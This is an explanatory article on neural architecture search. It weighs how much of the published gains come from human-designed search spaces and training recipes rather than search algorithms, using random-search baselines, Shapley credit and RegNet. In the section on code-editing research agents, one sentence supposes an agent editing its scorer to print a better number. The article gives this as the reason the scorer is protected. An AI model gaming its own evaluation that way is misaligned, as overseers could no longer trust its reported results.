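# How much the human-designed search space explains the success of automated machine learning research

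## What an automated search for better models consists of

Automated machine learning research uses computer programs to do work that machine learning researchers would otherwise do by hand, such as designing a neural network, choosing its training settings, or deciding which experiment to run next. These programs have always worked within limits set by people. When a program returns a good network, this raises the question of how much of the success is due to the program's search and how much to the people who set those limits.

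Researchers have studied this longest in neural architecture search (NAS), the automated search for the neural network layout that performs best on a given task. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple operations, and training adjusts the numerical weights in those operations until the outputs fit a set of examples. Ordinary training does not change the layout, or architecture, which specifies the number of layers, the operation in each, and which layer feeds which. Attempts to automate the choice of architecture go back to at least the late 1980s, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022), but the field stayed small until the work of Zoph and Le, described below. It then grew very quickly, and researchers took some time to notice how well networks picked at random within the same limits as the search could perform.

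### Space, algorithm, evaluation

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divided NAS methods into three parts, and later surveys have mostly kept the division. The search space is the set of candidate architectures. The search algorithm is the rule for choosing which candidate to try next. Evaluation scores each candidate, in the simplest case by training it in full and measuring its accuracy on data held back from training. These parts run in a loop, with the algorithm using the scores from evaluation to pick the next candidate from the space.

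White and colleagues write the whole task as one expression:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Here $a$ is an architecture, $\mathcal{A}$ is the search space, $w$ stands for the weights, and each $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, meaning a measure of error. The expression describes training each architecture until its weights fit the training examples as well as they can, then choosing the architecture with the lowest error on the held-back (validation) examples. This minimizing is only part of the work, because someone has to supply the search space, the dataset, the training procedure and a budget of computing time before the program can find $a$.

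### Zoph and Le's controller

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) describes an architecture as a string of symbols. A small recurrent network, called the controller, generates the string step by step, with each step depending on the earlier ones. For an image network, the controller chooses the size and number of filters in each layer. Filters are small windows of weights that slide across the image. Their height and width can each be 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, and a layer can have 24, 36, 48 or 64 of them. The controller can also connect a layer directly to any earlier one.

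The system then builds the network that the string describes, the "child network", trains it for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and measures its accuracy on 5,000 held-out images. That accuracy, cubed, becomes the controller's reward. The controller's own weights $\theta$ then move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1;\theta)\,(R_k - b)$$

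where $m$ is the number of child networks in a batch, $a_t$ is the $t$-th of the $T$ choices in a string, $R_k$ is the reward of the $k$-th child, and $b$ is a running average of earlier results. A child that beats the average raises the probability of every choice in its string, and a child that falls short lowers it. The rule has no way to tell which of the choices made the difference, so it needs a great many children. Zoph and Le trained 800 at a time on 800 GPUs, the processors on which neural networks usually run, and got through 12,800 for the image task.

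They tried the method on two problems that became the standard tests of the field. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small color photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as cat and truck. Papers report either accuracy on unseen test images or its complement, test error. Penn Treebank (PTB) is a small body of English text on which a network learns to predict each next word. The score there is perplexity,

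$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

with $p$ the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next, over a text of $N$ words. A perplexity of 60 means that the network is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 60 words, so lower is better.

On PTB the search reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier network. On CIFAR-10 it reached an error of 3.65%, slightly better than the 3.74% of a comparable hand-designed network. The controller's first CIFAR-10 networks, which had no pooling layers (layers that shrink the image as it passes through), got 5.50%. Letting the controller also choose strides, the distance a filter moves at each step, enlarged the space and gave a slightly worse 6.01%. Zoph and Le then allowed two pooling layers, at layers 13 and 24, grouped the other layers into blocks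 of three and offered smaller numbers of filters. The search in this revised space found a network with 4.47% error. They then added 40 filters to every layer of that network, which increased it from 7.1 to 37.4 million weights and reduced the error to 3.65%. The controller contributed to this result, but both large improvements followed changes that people made, first to the search space and then to the finished network.

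### Cells

Searching over whole networks was slow, and the result suited only the dataset on which the search had run. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, searched instead for a cell, a small module that they could copy and stack to make a network of any size. They had noticed that the best hand-designed networks of the time, such as ResNet and Inception, repeat one motif. Their search space includes a normal cell, which keeps the image's height and width, and a reduction cell, which halves them. Each cell consists of five blocks, and for each block the controller chooses two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine the results.

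The search could choose from 13 operations, which Zoph and colleagues picked for "their prevalence in the CNN literature" (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are filter-based networks used for images). They describe the overall layout of the cells as "manually predetermined". With these restrictions, the search ran on 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, compared with 22,400 for Zoph and Le's earlier search. Part of the reduction came from faster chips, and Zoph and colleagues estimate that the gain without them was about sevenfold. They also stacked more copies of a cell found on CIFAR-10 to build a network that set a record on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

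Cell spaces became perhaps the most popular kind of search space, and they illustrate a tradeoff. Elsken and colleagues point out that building in knowledge of what good architectures look like shrinks the space and makes the search easier, but "introduces a human bias" that may keep the search from finding building blocks nobody has thought of.

### Weight sharing and search by gradient

Even 2,000 GPU-days put the method out of most researchers' reach, and nearly all of that time went into evaluation. The older procedure trained a child network to the end, read off a single number and threw the weights away. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, kept them. Their method, ENAS, treats every candidate as a part of one large network that contains all the possible operations and connections at once. Each operation in the large network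 has its own weights, and a candidate borrows the weights of whichever operations it uses. ENAS alternates between two phases:

1. With the controller frozen, it samples candidates and trains the shared weights, for one pass through the training data.
2. With the shared weights frozen, it trains the controller, using each sampled candidate's score on validation data as the reward.

At the end of the search, the method samples several candidates, keeps the one that scores best and retrains it from scratch. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, less than a thousandth of the GPU time that Zoph and Le's search used.

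Sharing weights makes the scores less reliable, because weights that have to work for every candidate fit none of them especially well. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that even with separate training, four good PTB cells ranked differently after 300 epochs than after 3,600, and shared weights add further error.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, did away with the controller too. Between any two points of a cell, their method does not pick one operation from the menu $\mathcal{O}$. It runs all of them and takes a weighted mixture:

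$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\, o(x)$$

The numbers $\alpha$ now describe the architecture, and because they vary smoothly, the method can improve them in small steps by gradient descent, just as it trains ordinary weights. DARTS alternates between adjusting $\alpha$ to lower the validation loss and adjusting the weights to lower the training loss. When the search stops, it keeps only the strongest operation on each connection and the strongest connections into each point. In total, this took about four GPU-days for CIFAR-10, with a test error of 2.76%, and one GPU-day for PTB, with a perplexity of 55.7.

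Methods of this kind don't fit neatly into the three-part description. White and colleagues note that the search algorithm and evaluation become one process when the same training run both scores the candidates and guides the choice among them. The search space remains separate, and DARTS took its cell layout largely from the earlier work.

### How large a space is

Li and Talwalkar describe the DARTS space for PTB in enough detail to count it. The cell has eight nodes, numbered from 1 to 8. Node $i$ takes its input from one of the $i$ points before it (the cell's own input counts as point 0) and applies one of four operations: tanh, ReLU, sigmoid or identity. Node 1 therefore has $1 \times 4$ possibilities, node 2 has $2 \times 4$, and node 8 has $8 \times 4$. Multiplied together:

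$$8! \times 4^8 = 40{,}320 \times 65{,}536 \approx 2.6 \text{ billion cells}$$

Some of these are the same cell with its nodes numbered differently, so there are fewer distinct cells. Still, Liu and colleagues needed three GPU-days to train one finished PTB network, and at that rate, training every cell in the space would take about 22 million GPU-years.

Search spaces vary widely in size. The DARTS space for images holds about $10^{18}$ architectures, and the space of Zoph and colleagues about $10^{35}$. In Zoph and Le's Penn Treebank (PTB) experiment, the controller evaluated 15,000 of roughly $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible cells, or about one in four trillion. When a search samples such a small fraction and still finds a good network, the reason could be a clever algorithm, but it could equally be that good networks are common in the space. We can't tell which from the size of the space alone.

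### What people fixed by hand

Huge as they are, these spaces are thin slices of all possible networks. Wistuba, Rawat and Pedapati (2019), in *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search*, describe the template behind a typical cell space. It fixes the arrangement of the cells, the policy for varying the number of filters and often the first few layers outright. In the image experiments of Liu and colleagues, people decided all of the following:

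- The operations on offer. There were seven, plus a "zero" that stands for no connection, and all seven were standard parts of hand-designed networks.
- The stacking. Each cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it, and reduction cells sit one third and two thirds of the way through the network.
- Depth and width. The search ran on a small network of 8 cells with 16 channels (the number of filters at the start). The final one had 20 cells and 36 channels, which brought it to about the size of the networks it had to beat.
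- The training recipe. The final network trained for 600 epochs with several aids against overfitting, among them cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image.

The training recipe can matter more than the architecture, but it is easy to overlook because it leaves the architecture unchanged. Zoph and colleagues report that the same network has an error of 3.41% without cutout and 2.65% with it. That difference is about eight times the margin by which Zoph and Le's network had beaten its hand-designed rival.

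### Agents that edit code

A research agent is an AI system, now built on a language model, that proposes experiments, runs them, reads the results and decides what to try next. In autoresearch, a small public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the agent rewrites the training script of a small language model, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the change if a single validation score improves. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, turned the same task into a conventional search space of 14 settings with hand-set ranges, such as a depth of 4 to 24 layers. An agent that edits the code can make changes outside those 14 settings. In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), which used a far larger model, the agent changed the program that mixes the training data, an option that no fixed grid of settings contained. Ning, Li and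 colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, divide the loop into trials, each consisting of a hypothesis, a code edit that implements it, a measurement made outside the code being edited, and feedback for the next proposal. One of their tasks was to train a network to 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible, starting from a public recipe that took about 26 seconds.

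In these systems, people still fully control only one of the three parts, the evaluation. Ning and colleagues deliberately prevent the agents from editing the scorer, because an agent that could edit it could simply print a better number. The search algorithm is now mostly the language model's judgment, though people write the instructions and, in Ning and colleagues' system, divided the work among specialist roles. It is harder to say who sets the search space. People no longer list the candidates, and in some systems a language model draws up the list. But in Ning and colleagues' system, people choose which files the agents may edit, which results count as legal, and the starting recipe, which already incorporates years of other people's research.

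## Separating the contribution of the search space from that of the search algorithm

The claim that the search space explains most of a result can mean several things. It can mean that the typical network in the space was already good, so one picked at random would have performed nearly as well as the one the search found. It can mean that good networks were common enough for a crude search to find one with the same amount of compute. Or it can mean that changing the space would have altered the result more than changing the algorithm. These claims need different experiments, and one can be true while another is false. For example, if one network in fifty is excellent and the rest are useless, a single random pick almost always fails, but a crude search that tries 200 random networks succeeds about 98% of the time.

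### Random sampling and random search

Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, define two baselines that are easy to confuse. Random sampling draws one architecture from the space and returns it. This takes practically no time, and the expected score is the average score across the space. Random search draws and evaluates architectures until time runs out, then returns the best one.

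Lindauer and Hutter recommend that anyone proposing a new algorithm compare it with both random sampling and random search, giving random search the same computing time and the same way of scoring candidates. If random sampling does nearly as well as the algorithm, the search space and the training recipe explain the result. Some papers report this gap as a "relative improvement", the algorithm's gain as a percentage of the random-sampling score. If only random search does nearly as well, then trying many candidates helped, but the algorithm's way of choosing them did not. Lindauer and Hutter complain that many papers ran neither baseline, although random search often came within 0.5% of the best possible result on many benchmarks of the time.

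Random search does this well for a simple reason. Rank all the networks in a space and give each a position between 0 (the best) and 1 (the worst). A random draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of $k$ draws lies beyond position $t$ only if all $k$ of them do, which has probability $(1-t)^k$. The average position of the best draw is therefore

$$\int_0^1 (1-t)^k \, dt = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

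The best of 100 random draws ranks, on average, just inside the top 1% of the search space. The survey by White and colleagues gives the general rule of thumb that random search with $k$ evaluations reaches the top $100/k$ percent of the space on average. The chance that at least one of the $k$ draws falls in that range is only about 63% when $k$ is large.

A hundred random draws can be expected to reach the top 1% of a search space, whether it contains a thousand networks or $10^{18}$. If Zoph and Le had replaced their controller with 12,800 random draws, they could have expected to reach the top 0.008% of the same space.

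The rule doesn't specify how good the top 1% is. In the DARTS space, most accuracies lie close together, so a network in the top 1% is only slightly more accurate than most others. In a space where one network in a billion works, the top 1% is nearly all failures, and White and colleagues cite papers in which random search did poorly in large, diverse spaces. The rule also assumes that evaluation can identify the best of the $k$ draws. With short training runs or shared weights, the true rank of the highest-scoring draw may be well below the top.

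### Why the credit has no single division

Suppose that people have built one search space with great care, and that another is wide and nearly unconstrained. The accuracies in this table, in percent, are invented:

| Invented example | Random pick | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Wide space | 80 | 95 |
| Hand-built space | 96.5 | 97 |

Search improves on a random pick by 0.5 points in the hand-built space and by 15 points in the wide space. Switching from the wide space to the hand-built one adds 16.5 points with random picks and 2 points with search. All four figures are correct. They differ because the contribution of search depends on which space is used, and the contribution of the space depends on whether the pick is made at random or by search.

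From the worst cell of the table to the best, the total gain is 17 points. If the team improves the space first and then adds the search, the space gets credit for 16.5 points and the search for 0.5. In the other order, the search gets 15 and the space 2. Averaging over both orders gives

$$\text{space: } \frac{16.5 + 2}{2} = 9.25 \qquad \text{search: } \frac{15 + 0.5}{2} = 7.75$$

This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses it to divide credit among training settings. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, a contributor that changes nothing gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each contributor's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

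The same split can be reached by another route, which I think of as more informative about what is going on in the table.

The hand-built space alone adds 16.5 points, and the search alone adds 15. Together they add 17, which is 14.5 less than the sum, and the Shapley value subtracts half of that shortfall from each one's contribution. The shortfall means that the two are partly redundant, because a good space and a good search remove some of the same bad candidates.

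The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the space and the search can be added, but a team adds them in only one order. A team that already has the hand-built space will gain half a point from the search, whatever the search's Shapley value. The result also depends heavily on the starting point, as Wever and colleagues warn. If the wide space were so wide that a random pick from it scored 10, the level of guessing among ten classes, and the search reached 60, the hand-built space's share of the credit would rise from 54% to 71%, even though its own two scores had not changed.

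Computer engineers face the same difficulty. *Concorde* (2025), a study of predicting processor speed, describes a case in which a processor's cache and load queue (the buffer for pending memory reads) are both made smaller. If the load queue shrinks first, nearly all of the slowdown appears to come from the cache, but more of it appears to come from the load queue when the order is reversed.

A recent experiment with a research agent tried to divide the credit in practice. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, adapted Karpathy's autoresearch and ran 3,106 short training experiments under four conditions:

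- An agent could change both the architecture and the training settings.
- The same agent could change only the training settings.
- A program drew random architectures.
- The starting script stayed as it was.

On English text, the starting script scored 1.153 bits per byte (lower is better), tuning alone brought this to 1.147, and the full agent reached 1.123, so Wijaya credits architecture with 81% of the gain. On SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters, tuning alone achieved 151% of the full agent's gain. The same agent did worse there when it had more freedom and about the same number of trials, so widening the search space can hurt results when the budget is fixed.

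The 81% figure comes from adding tuning first and architecture second. No condition let the agent change only the architecture, so the figure for the reverse order and the average of the two are unknown. The agent also had a larger search space than the random architectures it was compared with, although Wijaya presents that comparison as holding the search space constant. The random draws came from a fixed grid of depths, widths and a few other choices, with default training settings, while the agent could edit anything in the training script. Any gap between their results therefore combines the effects of better guidance and greater freedom.

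### Comparing whole populations of networks

Measuring a real search space requires looking at more than its best network, because that result also depends on how many networks were sampled. In *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019) compared samples of 100 and 1,000 networks from the same space. In 90% of repeated trials, the best network came from the larger sample. If a paper reports only its best result and not the number of attempts, a gain from extra attempts can look like the result of a better idea.

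Their alternative is to sample networks at random, train them all, and compare the whole distribution of errors. For $n$ networks with errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the error distribution function is

$$F(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[e_i < e]$$

or the share of networks with an error below $e$. To compare two spaces, they take the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

$$D = \sup_e |F_1(e) - F_2(e)|$$

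$D$ is 0 when the curves coincide and 1 when every network in one space beats every network in the other. For the sets of 100 and 1,000, $D$ was 0.079, well within the range expected by chance.

Larger networks tend to have lower error, so a space full of large networks looks better than it is. Radosavovic and colleagues correct for this by dividing the range of sizes into $k$ bins and giving each network in a bin of $m_j$ networks the weight $1/(k\,m_j)$, so that every bin counts equally. They measure size by the number of parameters or multiply-add operations (flops). The correction removed most of a large gap in error between two spaces of ResNeXt networks, a common hand-designed type.

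"On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition" trained 100,000 networks on CIFAR-10, 25,000 from each of four conventional design spaces, and concluded that between 100 and 1,000 per space would have been enough. Training 500 takes about 250 GPU-hours, compared with about 100,000 GPU-hours for some architecture searches.

Two of the four spaces each contain 1,259,712 networks, built from the same choices of depth and width. They differ only in that the networks in one have residual connections, shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. Humans invented these shortcuts, which are the central idea of ResNet. Over 80% of the sampled networks with residual connections had an error under 8%, compared with about 15% of those without them.

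These shares translate into search effort. One random draw from the ResNet space meets the 8% mark about 80% of the time. For the same chance of success in the space without shortcuts, a search needs about ten draws, because

$$1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$$

At this threshold, one human idea helped as much as a tenfold random search. The search also has to train all ten networks to find out which one succeeded, whereas a single draw from the ResNet space needs no selection.

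The factor of ten depends on the threshold. If nearly every network passes, the two spaces are equally easy to search. If no network without shortcuts can pass, no number of draws from the space without shortcuts will produce a success. The factor also depends on the statistic used. A first success takes 1.25 draws on average in one space and 6.7 in the other, a ratio of about five. How common successes are can also affect which kind of search works best. *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of six research agents, found that greedy search tended to do better where improvements were plentiful and broader search where they were scarce.

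Radosavovic and colleagues then examined five search spaces from the NAS literature: NASNet (Zoph and colleagues), ENAS (Pham and colleagues), DARTS (Liu and colleagues), AmoebaNet and PNAS. AmoebaNet used an evolutionary search, and PNAS used a heuristic one.

| Space | Operations on offer | Nodes per cell | Possible cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 13 | 5 | $7.1 \times 10^{16}$ |
| AmoebaNet | 8 | 5 | $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ |
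| PNAS | 8 | 5 | $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ |
| ENAS | 5 | 5 | $5.1 \times 10^{12}$ |
| DARTS | 8 | 4 | $2.4 \times 10^{11}$ |

The cells from all five search spaces were stacked in the same way, and about 1,000 random networks from each space were trained with one recipe. After correction for network size, NASNet and AmoebaNet were clearly worse than the rest, and DARTS, the smallest space, was best. The largest gap was between DARTS and NASNet, at $D = 0.51$, which means that at some level of error, the share of networks that did better was 51 percentage points higher in the DARTS space. Random search was also more efficient in the better spaces.

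The newer papers thus had better search spaces as well as newer algorithms, and a reader who compared only their final results would have credited the algorithms with the gains from both. Radosavovic and colleagues suggest that at least part of the gain in each paper may have come from the space. The two contributions are even harder to separate in PNAS, whose designers dropped five operations that the NASNet search had never selected. An earlier algorithm had therefore helped people design a better space for the next one.

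An ordinary hand-designed space could match DARTS, the best of the five NAS spaces. The gap between DARTS and the better of the two ResNeXt spaces was only $D = 0.09$ after correcting for the number of weights, and DARTS was slightly ahead after correcting for flops. In a repeat on ImageNet, with about 100 networks per space, the five NAS spaces ranked in the same order, and the comparison by number of weights was again nearly a tie. But the NAS spaces led by a considerable margin after correcting for flops, so their elaborate cells did use computation more efficiently, at least on ImageNet.

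All of this concerns random picks. In terms of the invented table, it fills in the first column for several real spaces and leaves the second column blank. Radosavovic and colleagues did make one small comparison of finished networks, which brings in the training recipe as a third contributor. The figures are test errors on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Network | Weights (millions) | Basic recipe | DARTS recipe |
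|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 | 5.91 | 3.65 |
| Best ResNeXt, widened | 2.5 | 4.90 | 2.75 |
| Best network from the DARTS search | 3.4 | 5.21 | 2.63 |

The better training recipe removed more than two points of error from every network. The network from the DARTS search beat the ResNeXt network by 0.12 points with that recipe but lost by 0.31 points with the basic one. Lindauer and Hutter cite similar proportions for the DARTS space, where improvements to training and network width contributed about 3 points and choosing the best architecture contributed less than 1.

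### RegNet

In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) set out to improve the search space itself. They started from a loose space called AnyNetX, whose networks have four stages, each with four free settings: the number of blocks, their width, the bottleneck ratio (how far a block narrows its channels internally) and the group width (how many channels a filter handles together). At each step they sampled about 500 networks, trained each for ten epochs on ImageNet, looked for patterns among the good ones, and turned a pattern into a restriction. They kept the restriction if the error distribution did not get worse.

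| Restriction added | Free dimensions | Possible designs |
|---|---|---|
| None (AnyNetX) | 16 | $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Same bottleneck ratio in all stages | 13 | $6.8 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Same group width in all stages | 10 | $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Width never falls from stage to stage | 10 | $1.3 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Number of blocks never falls | 10 | $5.5 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Widths follow a stepped line (RegNet) | 6 | $3.0 \times 10^{8}$ |

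The first two restrictions left the error distribution almost unchanged, so the freedom they removed had been of no use. The next two improved it. The last came from plotting the widths of the best 20 networks, which together rose roughly along a straight line. For block $j$ the line is

$$u_j = w_0 + w_a \cdot j$$

with starting width $w_0$ and slope $w_a$, and a further setting rounds it into steps so that all blocks in a stage have the same width. The resulting space had a better average than AnyNetX and kept its best networks. About 32 random draws were now likely to yield a good one. For the final networks, Radosavovic and colleagues simply took the best of 25 random settings at each level of computing cost.

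By the usual accounting, the search algorithm contributed very little to RegNet, but people had already searched among whole design spaces by comparing their error distributions. If they trained 500 networks for each of the six spaces, that search took 3,000 short training runs, about as much computation as training 30 standard ResNet-50 networks in full. Whether this counts as designing the space or as searching depends partly on how one defines the two.

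RegNets compared well with both hand-designed and searched networks. With the same basic training, a RegNet had an error of 21.7% on ImageNet, against 23.2% for ResNet-50, and needed fewer flops. EfficientNet, which came partly from architecture search, did better at the smallest size, with an error of 24.9% against RegNet's 25.9%. At the largest size, RegNet had an error of 20.1% against EfficientNet's 21.5%, and ran in less than a quarter of the time. However, the same large EfficientNet had originally reached 16.7% with its own longer and richer training recipe, and the comparison doesn't show which family would gain more from such a recipe.

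Researchers kept using RegNet networks for years. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021) trained one with 700 million weights on random internet images, partly because the family is easy to scale. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) tried RegNet variants while developing a model with 10 billion weights. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) still includes many RegNets among its models.

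The procedure behind them was resource-intensive and needed people to study the plots. *Design Principle Transfer in Neural Architecture Search via Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 for the analysis instead. GPT-4 is given a set of good architectures written as code and prompted to identify their shared patterns and turn them into restrictions on the search space. An ordinary evolutionary search then runs in the restricted space, and GPT-4 revises its principles based on the results. On a benchmark of about 15,000 small networks, GPT-4 produced three principles that human experts had already published, such as avoiding average pooling, and two of its own. The search then reached 94.36% on CIFAR-10 after training 4.9 networks on average, whereas the same evolutionary method in the full space reached 93.92% after training more than 500.

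The figure of 4.9 excludes the large amount of computation used to train the benchmark's candidate networks. GPT-4 had started from the 50 best networks in the same space on ImageNet, which the system could look up only because the benchmark's makers had already trained the candidates. The experts' principles may also have been in GPT-4's training data. Still, a language model performed a step that people had performed for RegNet, and a search algorithm can have as little left to do in a space narrowed by a machine as in one narrowed by people. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), random search and evolution each won three tasks inside a space that an AI agent had built.

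## Random baselines for neural architecture search

Early papers on architecture search compared their methods with very few random networks. Pham and colleagues trained one per task. Liu and colleagues tried 8 on Penn Treebank (PTB) and 24 on CIFAR-10. On average, the best of 8 random networks ranks only in the top 11% of a search space, and the best of 24 in the top 4%. In 2019, three groups published larger and fairer comparisons, in which random networks did far better than the earlier papers had suggested. The question of how much of an automated search's success comes from its search space dates largely from these results.

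### Cheap evaluation for random search

Liu and colleagues gave their random baseline about as much computing time as DARTS. It covered so few networks because they trained each one separately, which took about four GPU-hours each on CIFAR-10, while DARTS used shared weights. Li and Talwalkar tested two versions of random search that also reduced the computation needed to evaluate each network, both in the DARTS search spaces.

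One version of random search uses early stopping. It trains each random network for a single epoch, gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats this up to 300 epochs, so bad networks use very little compute. It evaluated more than 300 PTB cells in two GPU-days and more than 700 CIFAR-10 networks in nine.

The other version uses weight sharing, but without a controller or gradient descent to choose the architecture. For each small batch of training data, it draws a random architecture and updates only the weights that architecture uses. It then scores thousands of random architectures with the shared weights and retrains the best one from scratch. Li and Talwalkar ran this four times for each result and kept the best of the four, as Liu and colleagues had done with DARTS.

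| Method | PTB test perplexity | CIFAR-10 test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' random baseline | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| Random search, early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random search, weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78 |

Early stopping alone closed about four fifths of the published gap between random search and DARTS on PTB, and half of it on CIFAR-10. With weight sharing, random search came out slightly ahead on PTB, but that lead is too small to mean much, because a second run with different random seeds reached a worse perplexity of 56.5. On CIFAR-10, six runs of this method gave errors between 2.85% and 3.00%, averaging 2.92%, so DARTS probably keeps a small advantage there.

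The random search also had some human help. With DARTS's shared-weight settings, the four random search trials on CIFAR-10 averaged an error of 3.45%, compared with 2.94% for the DARTS rerun at the same stage. Li and Talwalkar then trained the shared weights for longer and enlarged the shared network, which lowered the average to 3.03%. On PTB, random search matched DARTS from the start.

Hand-designed networks were also competitive. The LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, reached a perplexity of 56.3 on PTB after the same early-stopping procedure tuned its training settings. Another LSTM with an improved output layer reached 54.4, better than any cell in the table.

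These results suggest that good networks were common enough for a crude method to find one on the same budget. They do not show how good a single randomly chosen network would have been.

### A single random pick

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*. They ran the published code of several search methods with ten random seeds each, trained each method's ten winning networks in full, and compared them with ten random networks trained the same way. The methods included ENAS, DARTS and NAO. NAO turns each architecture into a list of numbers, learns to predict accuracy from that list, and adjusts the list to raise the predicted accuracy. In the table, $p$ is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the method were no better or worse than random selection.

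| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | $p$ | PTB validation perplexity | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 96.44 ± 0.19 | | 60.13 ± 0.65 | |
| NAO | 96.86 ± 0.17 | <0.01 | 61.99 ± 1.95 | 0.02 |
| ENAS | 96.79 ± 0.11 | 0.01 | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 0.73 |
| DARTS | 96.62 ± 0.23 | 0.20 | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 0.62 |

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues conclude that no method significantly outperforms random sampling. That holds for PTB, where NAO was significantly worse, but it is too strong for CIFAR-10, where both ENAS and NAO beat random sampling in the paper's own tests. The gains were 0.35 and 0.42 percentage points. Since randomly sampled architectures misclassified only 3.56% of images, the two searches removed about a tenth of the errors.

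The same experiment shows how much luck and selection can raise a published score. When Yu, Sciuto and colleagues retrained the network that Liu and colleagues published, it reached 97.15%. Ten new DARTS searches averaged 96.62%, and the best reached 96.80%. The gap between the published network and a typical DARTS result was about three times the gap between a typical DARTS result and a random pick.

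Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, extended the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets. For each pairing of method and dataset, they trained eight networks found by the method and eight sampled at random from its search space, all with the method's training recipe. Because both groups share the space and the recipe, any difference between them should come from the search. The paper reports it as relative improvement ($RI$), the difference in average accuracy as a percentage of the random networks' average.

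| Dataset | Lowest $RI$ | Average of 8 methods | Highest $RI$ | Methods below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.48 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of objects) | −3.44 | 0.1 | 2.87 | 4 |
| Sport8 (sports scenes) | −2.05 | −0.1 | 0.67 | 3 |
| MIT67 (indoor scenes) | −1.53 | 0.3 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | −2.48 | 0.0 | 1.47 | 3 |

Of the 40 values, 13 are negative and the median is 0.24. Only PDARTS, a refinement of DARTS, was above zero on all five datasets. ENAS had an $RI$ of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and −3.44 on CIFAR-100, where its search made the results worse.

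### How little the networks differ

To find out why randomly chosen networks did so well, Yang and colleagues drew 214 of them from the DARTS search space and trained each with the DARTS recipe. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. If the accuracies are normally distributed, roughly one random network in six does at least as well as the published DARTS result of 97.24%.

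Part of even this small spread is noise. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random networks twice, changing only the random seed, and the accuracy of a network moved by 0.13 points on average. For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, two trainings of the same network differ on average by

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma$$

which puts $\sigma$ at about 0.12. Squaring 0.12 and 0.23 to compare variances, about a quarter of the variation among the 214 networks is the luck of the seed. A search in this space is trying to tell apart networks that a full training run can barely tell apart.

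Changes that people make by hand had much larger effects than search. Yang and colleagues trained eight random DARTS-space networks under ten recipes. The plainest was 600 epochs with no extras. The richest had 1,500 epochs, wider layers and several aids against overfitting, including AutoAugment, a set of image distortions selected by an earlier automated search. Accuracy differed by more than 3 percentage points between these two recipes, while the largest gain from any search method on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the richest recipe, the best of the eight random networks reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the best published result of the time.

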